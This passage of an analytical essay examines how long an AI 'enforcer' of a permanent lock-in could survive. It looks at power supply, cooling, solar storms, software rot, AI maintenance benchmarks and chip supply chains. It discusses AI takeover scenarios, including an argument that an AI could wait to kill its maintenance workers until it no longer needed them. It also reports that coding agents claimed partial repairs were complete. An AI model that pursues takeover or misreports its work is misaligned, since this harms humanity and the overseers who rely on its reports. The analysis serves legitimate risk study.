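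Both grids kept working for years despite poor maintenance, so an enforcer whose machines did most of the necessary repairs might have frequent power cuts for a long time before it lost its grid permanently. But both grids still had people working on them. In South Africa, recovery took three years of intensive work by a company that could still buy parts and hire specialists.

### A separate power supply for a data centre

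An enforcer could avoid many of these problems by giving its data centres their own power. One megawatt would run about 650 H100 GPUs, including their servers and cooling. The table gives typical figures for plants with regular maintenance, and unattended equipment would often fail sooner.

| Equipment | Typical life | Work it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 25–30 years or more, losing 0.5–0.8% of output a year | Cleaning, clearing vegetation |
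| Inverters | 10–15 years | Replacing fans, filters and capacitors |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 10–15 years | Temperature control, replacing weak modules |
| Hydroelectric turbines and generators | 30–50 years | Lubrication, clearing debris, working the floodgates |
| Geothermal plants | 30 years or more | Drilling new wells, removing mineral deposits |
| Nuclear plants | 60–80 years, with many parts replaced | Refuelling every 18–24 months, constant safety checks |

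Solar panels have no moving parts and age slowly. At a test plant that opened in Lugano, Switzerland, in 1982, most panels still produced more than 80% of their original power after 35 years. A panel that lost 0.5% of its output each year would still produce 61% of its original power after a century, and one that lost 0.75% would produce 47%. An enforcer could make up for either loss by installing about twice as many panels as it needed. But no solar plant is a century old, and cracked glass, corrosion or failed solder could make a panel fail much earlier.

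The inverter is usually the first major part of a solar plant to fail. It turns the panels' direct current into alternating current and contains capacitors, fans and power transistors that wear out. At SunEdison, an American solar company, inverters accounted for 43% of repair requests. Suppose a site needs one working inverter and has ten, all switched on, with an average life of 12 years. The last would fail after about 35 years if the risk of failure didn't rise with age, but after about 19 years with the wear-out curve used earlier for chips.

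A purpose-built site could do without the inverter, because chips run on direct current and simpler converters could connect the panels to the servers. Those converters would still contain transistors and capacitors, though designers could choose longer-lasting types. Ordinary solar installations would be less useful, because many home systems shut down when the grid does, to protect people repairing the lines.

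A solar site also needs about 14 megawatt-hours of batteries to run a one-megawatt data centre through a 14-hour winter night. Without them it could compute only in daylight. Sites around the world could take turns computing, but then the enforcer would depend on undersea cables, which ships have to repair well over a hundred times a year.

Hydropower needs no batteries, and its large, slow machines can last a very long time. A plant at Mechanicville, New York, has run since 1898 with much of its original machinery, but people have maintained it. At an unattended plant, floating branches can block the water intake and bearings can run dry. A flood can also destroy a dam if nobody opens the gates, so a small plant on a river without a high dam would be safer. Sediment also gradually fills reservoirs, which lose very roughly 0.5% to 1% of their capacity a year worldwide.

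Geothermal plants supply steady power in any weather, but their wells lose output as underground pressure falls or minerals clog the pipes. Larderello in Italy has produced geothermal electricity commercially since 1913 because operators have kept drilling new wells and replacing plants.

Nuclear fuel stores the most energy for its volume. Una gives 500 days as a typical time between refuellings and mentions plants that ran for more than 700 days. The newest US submarines can go over 30 years without refuelling, but trained crews run their reactors. Plutonium generators like the Voyagers' need no repairs, but each probe started with only about 470 watts, less than one H100 GPU can draw.

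A well-designed site with solar panels, spare converters and spare batteries could plausibly run for 20 to 30 years without maintenance. Nobody has tested such a site, so this is a judgement based on how long its parts last. The earlier estimate for a fleet of ageing chips is about the same, so the power and the chips at such a site would fail at around the same time.

### Cooling and water

Chips turn almost all of the electricity they use into heat. A dense AI rack draws about 120 kilowatts. If its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water and outside cooling stops, the water warms by one degree Celsius about every 3.5 seconds, or 30 degrees in under two minutes. The chips would then slow down or switch themselves off. This prevents damage, but the outage continues until something repairs the cooling.

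Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, commonly about 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would use about 4.3 million litres a day. If it relies on the public water supply, it could run out of water before its generators run out of diesel. Petermann and colleagues found that many German water reservoirs and their emergency power could cover interruptions of only a few hours. Evaporation also concentrates minerals and encourages bacteria, so without chemical treatment the cooling equipment gradually clogs.

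Dry cooling avoids this problem. It circulates liquid through closed pipes and large radiators, much like a car's, and uses almost no water, but its pumps and fans run constantly. Pump seals often last only three to five years, which makes them the shortest-lived essential part of many dry systems. Chillers, which cool the liquid below the outside temperature, last 20 to 25 years with maintenance, and a site in a cold climate may not need them.

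A site could also cool its computers without pumps by using sealed heat pipes. Liquid in the pipe evaporates at the warm end, rises as vapour, condenses at the cold end and flows back down. More than 100,000 heat pipes have helped to keep the ground frozen under the Trans-Alaska Pipeline since the 1970s, although gas has built up in many of them and made them less effective. Computers cooled this way would have to be less tightly packed than today's AI racks, but an enforcer with modest computing needs could accept that.

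### Solar storms and transformers

The failures described so far are local enough that other sites could survive them. The National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) sorts the causes of grid failure partly by how much warning they give. A severe geomagnetic storm usually gives between 15 hours and three days of warning, but can affect grids on several continents at once. It begins when the Sun throws out a cloud of charged particles that disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. The changing field drives currents through long power lines and into transformers, the machines that raise or lower voltage.

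In March 1989, a geomagnetic storm brought down Quebec's grid in about 90 seconds and left six million people without power for around nine hours. The Carrington event of 1859 was stronger. Published estimates of the chance of another storm that size range from under 2% to about 12% per decade.

Experts disagree about how much equipment an extreme geomagnetic storm would destroy. In 2010, the engineer John Kappenman estimated that such a storm could put more than 300 large US transformers at risk. Two years later, the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids concluded that a voltage collapse was more likely than widespread transformer damage. Operators could probably recover from a collapse within hours or days, but replacing hundreds of transformers would take years.

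Large transformers can weigh up to 400 tonnes, and manufacturers build most of them to order. In mid-2025, the research firm Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait at 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid. The waits would be longer if the factories lost power.

A substation lasts much longer on average if failed transformers are replaced quickly. Suppose it can run on either of two transformers, and each has a 1% chance of failing per year. If a replacement takes 128 weeks, the repair formula for two copies gives the substation an average life of about 2,200 years. With a spare on site that machines can install in a month, the average is about 60,000 years. Neither figure would apply if a storm destroyed both transformers and the spare.

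An enforcer could protect itself from geomagnetic storms fairly easily. It could disconnect its transformers when a storm approached, which would interrupt the power but save the equipment. Small data centres beside their own power plants would be safer still, because the currents that storms induce build up over long power lines. These storms are therefore much more dangerous to an enforcer that relies on national grids than to one with many separately powered sites.

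### Eruptions and asteroid impacts

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that an AI civilisation with copies in many places could survive global natural disasters that would ruin a human one. Large eruptions and asteroid impacts cause global damage mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years. This kills plants and the animals that eat them, but machines could keep running on nuclear power or several years of stored energy. A much larger object could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are far rarer, and future technology could probably detect and deflect asteroids.

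The energy part of this argument holds up well. Running a 100-megawatt data centre through three dark years would take about 2.6 billion kilowatt-hours. Diesel generators would burn about 660 million litres of fuel, roughly the cargo of two of the largest oil tankers. A nuclear plant would need only six to eight tonnes of fuel. An institution that controls the world's economy could supply either.

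Keeping the reserve ready is harder. In 2018, Jonathan Rougier and colleagues estimated that the largest class of eruption, which throws out at least a trillion tonnes of material, happens about once every 17,000 years, with a range of 5,200 to 48,000 years. Most older estimates were longer. If a backup generator lasts 30 years in storage, the enforcer would have to replace it more than 560 times in the average interval between eruptions. The enforcer would also have to keep testing the generator, since even a well-maintained one like Trillo's may not start.

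Volcanic ash can short-circuit power lines when it gets wet, and it clogs radiators and covers solar panels. Sites far from the eruption would escape the thickest ash, which is another reason for having redundant sites.

The paper cites Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. If that risk stayed constant, such a catastrophe would happen once per million years on average. A lock-in would then have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years, even if nothing else could end it. To have even odds of lasting that long, it could face an average of only 0.7 fatal events of any kind per million years.

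Ord's figure is for humans, however, and nearly all of it comes from supervolcanoes. An AI civilisation with its own energy should do much better, because machines don't need harvests. But the figure leaves out geomagnetic storms, as does the paper's list of the biggest natural risks. Such a storm is unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people lived without electricity for most of their history, but it is a greater danger to AI, which can't run without electricity.

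The next table compares how often these events occur with how many are allowed to be fatal to the enforcer. The limit is the power supply's equal share of the total, 0.12 fatal events per million years, and the table applies the whole share to each type of event separately.

| Event | Average interval | Expected in a million years | Largest share that may be fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm like that of 1859 | About 150 years | 6,700 | 1 in 56,000 |
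| Largest class of eruption | 17,000 years | 59 | 1 in 490 |
| Asteroid 1 km wide or more | 500,000 years | 2 | 1 in 17 |
| Asteroid 10 km wide or more | 100 million years | 0.01 | All |

The rarest disasters pose the smallest problem for the enforcer. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs are so infrequent that it could meet the target even if every one were fatal. Astronomers have already found more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA changed a small asteroid's orbit by crashing a spacecraft into it. Storms are the most demanding because the enforcer would face thousands of them, and its protections would have to work through nearly every one.

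A disaster could also end the lock-in without destroying the data centres, by stopping the factories that make their replacement parts for longer than the existing parts last. The lock-in would probably survive a three-year interruption, since inverters, batteries and chips usually last much longer than that, but the enforcer would need large stores of spares to get through 30 years. The factories and the machines that repair them would therefore need protected power as much as the data centres do.

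## Software that nobody updates

Software doesn't wear out the way pumps and chips do. A program that gives the right answer today will give the same answer in a thousand years if its files are intact, its computer works and everything else it relies on stays the same. Usually, the other things it relies on change before the files or the computer fail. Programs read clocks, check certificates, look up addresses and control particular hardware. When those things change, unchanged code can stop working, a problem engineers call software rot. Some programs also fail just because they have run for too long.

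### Faults that build up while a program runs

A program takes up memory as it works and should release it afterwards. If a bug makes the program keep a little each time, it has a memory leak, and the computer eventually runs out of memory. A server with 100 gigabytes of free memory and a leak of 10 megabytes an hour would run out in about 14 months.

A memory leak can stay hidden until something else fails. In October 2012, Amazon replaced a broken server that collected data from its storage machines in Virginia. The new server's address didn't reach all of Amazon's internal name servers, so some storage machines kept trying to contact the old one. The failed attempts triggered a leak, and a few days later enough machines were short of memory to bring down Reddit and other large websites.

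Small errors in timekeeping can also add up. In 1991, the American Patriot missile system counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the software cut the number off after 24 bits and lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia had been running for about 100 hours, and its timing was off by a third of a second. According to the US General Accounting Office, this shifted the radar's search area for an incoming Scud missile by 687 metres. The battery didn't fire, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in about a minute, but the army had warned operators about "very long" running times without saying how long that was.

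Such errors can hit every copy at once. In 2015, the US aviation regulator ordered airlines to regularly shut off and restart the electrical power on Boeing 787s, because a counter in the generator control units overflowed after 248 days, the limit for a 32-bit counter of hundredths of a second. If a plane's four main units had started together, all four would shut down together, possibly in flight. The spare units gave no protection because they ran the same code.

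Regular restarts prevent most of these failures. Researchers at Bell Labs proposed this approach in 1995 under the name "software rejuvenation", and an enforcer could easily automate it. It would have to restart its machines at different times, so that the others stayed in control and no hidden counter ran out on every machine on the same day.

### Expiry dates and outside services

Computers use certificates, signed files with an expiry date, to prove their identity to each other. On 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in network software made by Ericsson. About 32 million people in Britain lost mobile data for most of a day, and tens of millions of customers in Japan lost service for several hours.

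An expired certificate can also disable surveillance without anyone noticing. In 2017, attackers stole the personal data of more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax. A congressional inquiry found that a device meant to inspect network traffic had let it through uninspected for 19 months because the device's certificate had expired. When staff renewed the certificate, they noticed the suspicious activity almost immediately. An enforcer's monitoring could fail in the same way while all its machines appeared to be working.

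Clocks have built-in limits too. Many older systems store the time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970, which will overflow on 19 January 2038. The original GPS signal numbers its weeks from 0 to 1,023 and then starts again. When that happened in April 2019, a New York City wireless network that served traffic lights and police licence-plate readers went down for more than a week.

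Other programs stop because they can't reach a service that somebody else runs. The internet's name system, which turns names into numerical addresses, depends on digital signatures at its root. About four times a year, key holders meet in person at one of two guarded sites in the United States to renew them. In February 2020, a broken lock on a safe delayed the meeting by four days. Licence checks can also stop software that otherwise works. In August 2008, customers of the software company VMware couldn't start their virtual machines because the developers had mistakenly left an expiry date in the code.

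| What runs out | When | How an isolated system could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates for public websites | After 200 days at most | Issue its own, with no practical end date |
| Signatures at the root of the name system | Within about six months | Keep its own list of addresses |
| Agreement between two clocks that drift apart by a second a day | After ten months, if logins allow five minutes' difference | Let the machines correct each other |
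| GPS week numbers | Every 19.6 years | Use its own clocks |
| 32-bit Unix clocks | In 2038 | Use 64-bit clocks, which last 292 billion years |

All these fixes are easy if the designers make them in advance. Finding every old clock and certificate is much harder in a system built up over decades, which is the kind a regime would probably inherit.

### New hardware and old code

Software may also fail on better hardware. Windows 95 could crash while starting on AMD processors of 350 MHz or more, because a timing loop finished so quickly that the program divided by zero. In early 2025, the standard version of PyTorch, the software behind much AI research, couldn't use Nvidia's newest gaming GPUs until its developers released an update with code for the new design.

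An enforcer whose chips wear out within a few decades would face this problem with every new chip design. It could keep manufacturing the old chip, or it could write an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. An emulator is usually much smaller than all the software it keeps running, but each new type of machine needs an emulator that runs on it, so some programming would still be necessary.

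### How fast old code decays

Research code gives a rough idea of how fast software stops working when nobody updates it. In 2012, Jun Zhao and colleagues tested 92 scientific workflows, which are chains of programs that often call on outside databases. Nearly 80% failed to run or to produce the same result, although they were at most about five years old. If they all worked at first, their half-life was about two years or less. Outside services that had changed or disappeared caused around half of the failures.

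Code can last much longer when its authors look after it. In 2020, the journal *ReScience C* challenged scientists to rerun their own programs from at least ten years earlier. They proposed 43 papers and completed reports on 28, which corresponds to a half-life of about 16 years. The volunteers could repair what had broken, so unattended code would fail sooner.

In 2022, Ana Trisovic and colleagues ran more than 9,000 files of R code from a public archive, and 74% stopped with an error. Automatic cleaning, which fixed problems such as file paths that existed only on the author's machine, reduced this to 56%. Neither figure measures decay alone, because some research code never worked on anyone else's computer. These results suggest that ordinary networked software would start to fail within a few years, but they provide little evidence about software designed to run unattended.

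### One update, 8.5 million machines

Updating software prevents rot, but a faulty update can crash the computers that receive it. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running Falcon, its program for detecting attacks. The update was a small data file describing suspicious behaviour. It used 21 inputs, but Falcon's code supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list. Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error like this stops the whole computer.

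CrowdStrike's program for checking such files had a bug that let this one through. The company also sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a small group first. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimates that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls.

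The correction was available almost immediately, but most of the crashed machines couldn't receive it. Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so each restart led to another crash, usually before the computer connected to the network. Someone had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to type a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its chief executive said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its customers' machines were back in service after six days.

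Without people, many of those machines would have stayed down indefinitely. But some recovered after repeated restarts, when they happened to download the correction before crashing, and administrators could repair many cloud machines remotely. Microsoft has since added a recovery mode that lets a Windows computer fetch a fix even if it can't start normally. An enforcer could go further by keeping the previous version on every machine, with a small separate controller to restore it if the new version didn't start. It could also update a few machines first and wait for problems before updating the rest. These precautions make it much less likely that one bad update disables every copy (a common-cause failure), but they don't help if the fault takes a year to appear.

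### How well AI maintains software

An advanced AI system could maintain its own software, which is the main reason to doubt that software rot will limit how long a lock-in lasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that from August to mid-October, the company's coding agents finished, without human help, 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models and delivers their answers. An enforcer would need the second skill whenever it moved its AI to new hardware.

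Coding agents' unaided success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they give to agents, so the agents' ability may have grown by less than these figures suggest.

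Maintenance is harder than a single task because each change builds on earlier ones. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models carry out long series of changes to seven real software projects. Models that scored over 80% on isolated tasks scored at most 38% when they had to build on their own work. They kept adding new features successfully but also broke old ones, and errors accumulated faster than the models could fix them. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tested nine leading combinations of models and tools on successive upgrades of software packages, and they completed 44.8% of the required changes on average.

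*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which separates the difficulty of a task from the state of the code. AI agents worked on 50 Python projects, making an average of two series of three successive changes to each. They attempted each later change twice, once starting from code that human developers had written and once from their own earlier work. They completed the change with all earlier tests still passing in 33.6% of attempts on human code, but only 19.6% of attempts on their own.

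Nearly all of this gap came from faults already in the code. In two thirds of cases, the agents' own code was failing an earlier test when they began the next change, and in those cases they finished with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. When their earlier code passed all its tests, they did about as well as on human code (56.6% against 54.3%). The agents couldn't see these tests and nobody asked them to fix old faults, so the 1.9% doesn't show that they couldn't fix them. Pan and colleagues also used GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which weren't the strongest models available. The result is fairly encouraging for an enforcer, because its code might not become harder to maintain if it rejected every change that broke an old test.

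That rule would only be as good as the tests. In METR (2026), four maintainers of well-known software projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. The changes came from models released in 2024 and 2025.

Newer models maintain software better, but the gains are uneven. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models up to 20 rounds to update old versions of software, covering an average of 233 days of real development. Newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same company, and those released in 2026 made the largest gains. In more than three quarters of the projects, most models still broke something that had worked, while two Claude Opus models avoided this in over half. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, where agents repeatedly extend their own programs, the best model passes the core tests at 74%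 of the stages. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score for passing every test at a stage and at all earlier stages, at 16.3%, compared with 9.7% for the older GPT-5.2-Codex.

### AI as the operator on duty

An enforcer also has to repair software while it is running. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) put faults into working business applications and gave AI agents an hour to fix them. A repair counted only if the service recovered under continuing traffic and the fix survived a restart or a repeat of the original trigger. The best setup, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 64.3% of the time.

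The agents usually found something useful to do within minutes, but they were poor at judging whether they had finished. In tasks with several faults, they made only a partial repair 595 times, and reported the job complete in 549 of those cases. Longer reasoning raised the success rate only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest. People may still be much better at some of this work. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

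If an agent succeeds 64% of the time, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is about 1 in 27,000. An enforcer could restore the original state after each failure and try again. But it would need a reliable way to detect failures, and repeated attempts by the same model are likely to fail for the same reason.

Overlapping faults are harder still. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai et al., 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. No system repaired more than 2.4% of them before they ended by themselves. The best overall score, which also gives credit for detecting and locating faults, was 41.3 out of 100, and a fixed set of rules without AI scored 33.5. The test was much harsher than normal operation, with each fault lasting only 4 to 12 minutes, and the models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, weren't the strongest available. Still, the results suggest that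 an enforcer might cope badly if many things broke at once.

Automated recovery is also harder when faults spread between software and hardware. Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure*, analysed 72,550 repair tickets from one large AI platform. Almost half involved faults that spread among the hardware, its built-in software, the management programs and the system that assigns jobs. Such faults can escape detection, be misdiagnosed or trigger conflicting automatic repairs. Tickets that involved all four took 36.5 days to resolve on average, compared with 5.5 days for those confined to one.

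### Freezing the software

Most of the AI tests above measure how well agents change software to meet new requirements. A regime that wanted society to stay the same could avoid much of this work by freezing its software. It could keep its computers off the public internet, use its own clocks and certificates, restart from read-only copies and never add features. Its AI would still have to handle faults, but not regular upgrades. Freezing the software would also avoid the goal drift that updates can cause.

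One small precedent is an office server running NetWare, a 1990s operating system, which worked for more than 16 years without a restart. Its owner shut it down in 2013 because the bearings in its disks had become too noisy. An enforcer's software would be far more complicated, but its designers could make the most important parts unusually reliable. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a mathematical proof that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, does what its specification requires. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly.

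Freezing the software also leaves fewer opportunities for a fatal update, meaning one that disables every copy beyond recovery. For an enforcer to have even odds of lasting a million years, its software could average only about 0.12 fatal events over that period. If it installed 100 updates a year, no more than one in 830 million could be fatal. With one update per decade, the limit would be one in 830,000. Most bad updates wouldn't be fatal, but 830 million updates is still far more than anyone could test.

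An enforcer can't be completely isolated, because it has to watch people and send orders to its robots, and each connection gives opponents a way in. If the software never changes, they can study it for centuries, and a flaw they find will work against every machine that runs it. The regime would therefore need to remain able to repair its software, even if it rarely did so. Running different software on different machines would help, but it would mean more code to maintain.

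Software is therefore unlikely to remain a limit on how long a lock-in could last. Today's agents would probably damage a large, changing system if nobody supervised them for years, but their success rates are rising quickly and a frozen system would require much less of them. With careful design, its software could plausibly outlast its first generation of chips. After that, the enforcer would need either more chips of the same design or an AI that could reliably adapt the software to different ones.

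## Making replacement parts: the supply chain behind a chip

No company or country today can make an advanced AI chip by itself, even from an existing design. Nvidia's H100 depends on mines, chemical plants and factories on several continents, and people work at every step.

### From quartz to a server

The silicon in an H100 comes from quartz. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to remove its oxygen, and chemical plants then purify the silicon until no more than about one atom in a billion is an impurity. Only a handful of companies produce silicon this pure, led by Wacker in Germany and Hemlock in the United States. Their staff maintain the reactors and collect the silicon rods.

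Wafer makers melt the silicon in a crucible, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull out a large crystal, which they saw into thin discs called wafers. Five companies make roughly 80% of the wafers for advanced chips. Machines control the pulling, while people prepare each run and replace the crucible, which wears out quickly. The crucible is made with exceptionally pure quartz, most of which comes from two companies in Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped both in September 2024, but they were working again within weeks.

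A chip factory, or fab, then builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer. For each layer, machines add a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted material. Turning a wafer into finished chips can take hundreds of steps and up to six months, according to the *Strategic report* in the 2025 annual report of ASML, a Dutch equipment maker.

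Projecting the pattern is called lithography. The H100's finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the world's only maker of EUV machines. It has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers. One supplier, Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany, makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors. ASML warns investors that it would effectively be out of business if Zeiss couldn't deliver for a long time.

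The Taiwanese company TSMC owns the fab that makes the H100. *The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) puts TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing at about 90%. TSMC employs more than 90,000 people (TaiwanPlus, *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*). Vehicles on overhead rails already carry the wafers between machines. Much of the remaining human work is repairing and adjusting the machines and finding out why chips fail. The fab also needs hundreds of chemicals and gases, including light-sensitive coatings, and Japanese companies make around 90% of the most advanced of these coatings.

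An H100 also needs stacks of fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In a step called packaging, TSMC joins the memory and the processor on a shared piece of silicon and mounts them on a base. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes almost all of the insulating film used in these bases.

Finally, companies such as Foxconn and Quanta build the GPUs into servers. According to Nvidia's chief executive, the assembly that holds eight H100s has about 35,000 parts. Workers fit many of the boards, cables and cooling parts by hand. Pilots, drivers and port crews move the goods between all these steps. Even the simplest parts have long supply chains. According to Muldoon and colleagues, Nvidia has listed 259 companies as sources of just three metals, tantalum, tin and gold.

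### Servicing the machines

An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of tiny drops of molten tin every second. Some of the tin ends up on a nearby mirror, which technicians have to clean or replace. ASML's job advertisement *Technical Support Engineer* describes support staff who install, repair and maintain the machines at customers' fabs and teach the customers to use them. An undated ASML page from around 2024, *US Customer Support at a glance*, gives a total of more than 6,000 support engineers for more than 4,000 machines, or about three for every two machines. The fabs also have their own maintenance staff.

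With this care, the machines can last for decades. ASML reports that about 95% of the systems it has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, including nearly all units of a model from the early 1990s. The company wants to keep that model running until at least 2035, so it is redesigning obsolete electronics and recovering knowledge lost as experienced engineers retire.

### When a fab stops

Even a short power cut can ruin weeks of work, because many wafers spoil if a process stops partway through. In June 2019, the power failed for 13 minutes at a group of memory fabs in Yokkaichi, Japan. The fabs took about a month to return to normal, and Western Digital, which shared their output with another company, lost about six million terabytes of storage chips. The Texas power crisis of February 2021 shut down Samsung's fab in Austin. Samsung lost about 71,000 wafers and needed more than a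 month to restore full production.

Fires and explosions have similar effects. In October 2026, an explosion at an Intel fab in Israel killed two people and closed the plant for about two weeks. Intel expects to lose about $600 million in revenue over two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. Tsai (2026), in *Second fire in less than two weeks*, reports that fires repeatedly disrupted SK Hynix's memory plant at Cheongju, South Korea, with the latest forcing thousands of workers to evacuate. After a July 2026 fire at its wafer plant in Italy, GlobalWafers needed eight weeks for even a partial restart, which was slightly ahead of schedule, according to Chen (2026) in *GlobalWafers partially resumes Italy plant, restarts EPI production*.

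The helium shortage of 2026 shows how well people can work around a lost supplier. Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers. The US and Israeli war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off exports from Qatar, which had produced about 30% of the world's helium. Taiwan was badly exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Russia restricted its exports in April, and the US had sold its national helium reserve in 2024 (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*).

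Buyers found other sources, and by July the United States had become the main supplier of helium and similar gases to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). A physicist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said that neon could do the same job as helium but might cost 10,000 times as much. In early November, a chemist told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any company closing a plant over the shortage.

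None of these interruptions would seriously threaten an enforcer whose chips last for decades. An enforcer that ruled the world would also face fewer wars and export bans. But each interruption ended because people repaired the plant or found another supplier. If nobody can do either, a 13-minute power cut could close a fab permanently.

The fab also depends on another industry for helium, which producers mostly extract from natural gas. The world's known helium resources are roughly 40 billion cubic metres, a little over 200 years' supply at today's rate of use. A small enforcer would need far less and could recycle it, but over a million years it would probably have to get helium from the air, which contains only about five parts per million.

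### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts bases its argument on this dependence. In 2022, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts agreed that humans could lose this way, but replied that the AI could lose too, once nobody ran its power plants or replaced its GPUs. Engineers learn much of what they know about chip-making through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found that knowledge hard to copy.

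AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to do everything itself, but only practice could make it sure of its skills. People would find it much easier to notice an AI running its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Robots with hands as good as ours would help, but very few people could run a chip factory even though most have such hands, so the AI would still need practice.

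The argument also assumes that the AI has long-term goals, since otherwise it might not care about surviving. That assumption is safe for an enforcer, because its purpose is to keep something in place for a very long time.

A commenter on the post argued that it overstates the obstacles because it doesn't consider how an AI would try to solve them. An AI able to kill everyone at once would presumably notice that it still needed people, and could wait until it didn't. If it had first secured its power supply and some robots, it might also have years to learn chip-making afterwards. The post's argument is therefore a strong reason for an AI not to kill its maintenance workers too early, but it doesn't show that the AI would always need them. The argument is convincing as of December 2026, because most grids would fail within days of losing their staff.

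### Simpler ways to make chips

Companies built today's supply chain to make enormous numbers of chips cheaply, so it may be more complex than chip-making requires. In 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 technologies for 534 customers. An enforcer could manage with a handful of designs and one or two technologies. It would also inherit thousands of lithography machines but need only a few, so it could take the rest apart for spares.

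The enforcer could avoid EUV. TSMC made the earlier A100 with older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which ASML, Nikon and Canon all sell. Chinese researchers have outlined a way to use DUV to make chips more advanced than the H100, according to DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026). That is still only a research plan, but the enforcer could keep using chips like the A100.

Electron-beam lithography is another option. It draws the pattern directly with a beam of electrons, so it needs neither EUV light nor Zeiss's mirrors. Fabs don't use it for mass production because it is extremely slow. With typical settings, a single beam takes about 12 days to draw one layer on one wafer, while ASML's current EUV machine takes about 16 seconds.[^]

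An enforcer with few chips could tolerate that. Suppose it runs 1,000 H100s that last 14 years on average, the earlier estimate for a 3.3% failure rate with wear-out. It would need about 70 new ones a year. If each wafer yields 30 good processors, three wafers a year are enough. Drawing each wafer's roughly 80 layers would keep about eight single-beam machines busy. Machines with some 260,000 beams already exist for making the master patterns that other lithography machines project. At their speed, a layer would take about three hours, so one machine could finish the three wafers in a month. Memory would take perhaps another ten wafers a year, which the same machine could probably also handle.

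This removes the hardest machine from the supply chain but leaves hundreds of other steps, each of which needs pure materials and well-adjusted equipment. Defects would also be hard to diagnose in a fab that made only a dozen wafers a year, because engineers find the causes by comparing large numbers of chips. An enforcer would probably have to make many more chips than it needed just to keep the process working.

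### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, doubts that machines could learn all this soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but their machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because running them depends on details known by thousands of people in Taiwan, such as which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine.

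Ajeya Cotra replies that companies may train AI systems on this unwritten knowledge before anything happens to the workers, because automating their jobs would be profitable. She adds that AI systems may also learn well enough not to need this training. They could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

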